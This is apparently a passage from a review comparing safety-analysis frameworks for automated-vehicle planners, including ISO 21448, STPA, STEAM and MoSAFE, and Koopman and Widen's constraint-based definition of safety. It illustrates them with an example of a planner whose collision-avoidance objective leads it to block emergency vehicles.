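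Koopman and Widen propose defining a system as safe when it meets all of its safety constraints, which are limits on risk or other aspects of the system that follow from stakeholders' requirements. They also extend the definition of risk to include patterns of harm. For example, 11 of the 74 incidents took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Someone who assessed each incident separately could overlook that concentration.

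The proposal suits some failures caused by proxies. A company might train a planner to avoid collisions and find that it stops whenever it is uncertain. The planner could have an excellent collision rate and still repeatedly block fire engines. Under a constraint against obstructing emergency vehicles, this behavior would count as unsafe even if the planner had no faults and met its original specification.

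Someone must still think of the constraint, and omitting it has much the same effect as omitting a requirement. Engineers also cannot tell from the new definitions whether to change the reward, the data or the braking rules. Koopman and Widen left methods for achieving safety outside the scope of their paper.

### What each approach requires an analyst to decide

The table compares the approaches using the planner that loses only 100 points for a crash. The entries in the last column are interpretations.

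| Approach | What the analyst decides | Where the low crash penalty belongs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Whether the specification or the technical capability was inadequate | Specification, if the reward is part of it |
| Risk Management Core | Whether hazardous behaviour follows the written rules or departs from them | A departure, if the written rules are safe |
| STEAM and MoSAFE | Which patterns of error are dangerous, and how often they may occur | A planning error, judged against the desired policy |
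| STPA | Which control actions are unsafe, and why the controller takes them | The control algorithm, or the decision to approve it |
| Catalogue of five limitations | Which known weakness the network has | No entry |
| Assurance based on uncertainty | Which doubts about the safety argument remain | An objection to using the reward as evidence |
| DeepMind's three areas | Whether the problem concerns purpose, disturbances or oversight | Specification, between the ideal and the design |
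| Koopman and Widen | Which constraints the vehicle must meet | The cause of a breached constraint on crashes |

An engineer could combine several of these proposals. For instance, Koopman and Widen's constraints could define what the planner must avoid, and MoSAFE could set limits on the errors that lead to it. DeepMind's distinction would then help the engineer check whether the reward matches those constraints.

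The evidence for these approaches is mostly worked examples. The Risk Management Core bases its risk figures on rough assumptions, *STEAM & MoSAFE* presents one case study, and Pavlitska and colleagues rate risks by judgement. These examples show that engineers can carry out the analyses, but not that a team using them would find better repairs than a team using ISO's two categories.
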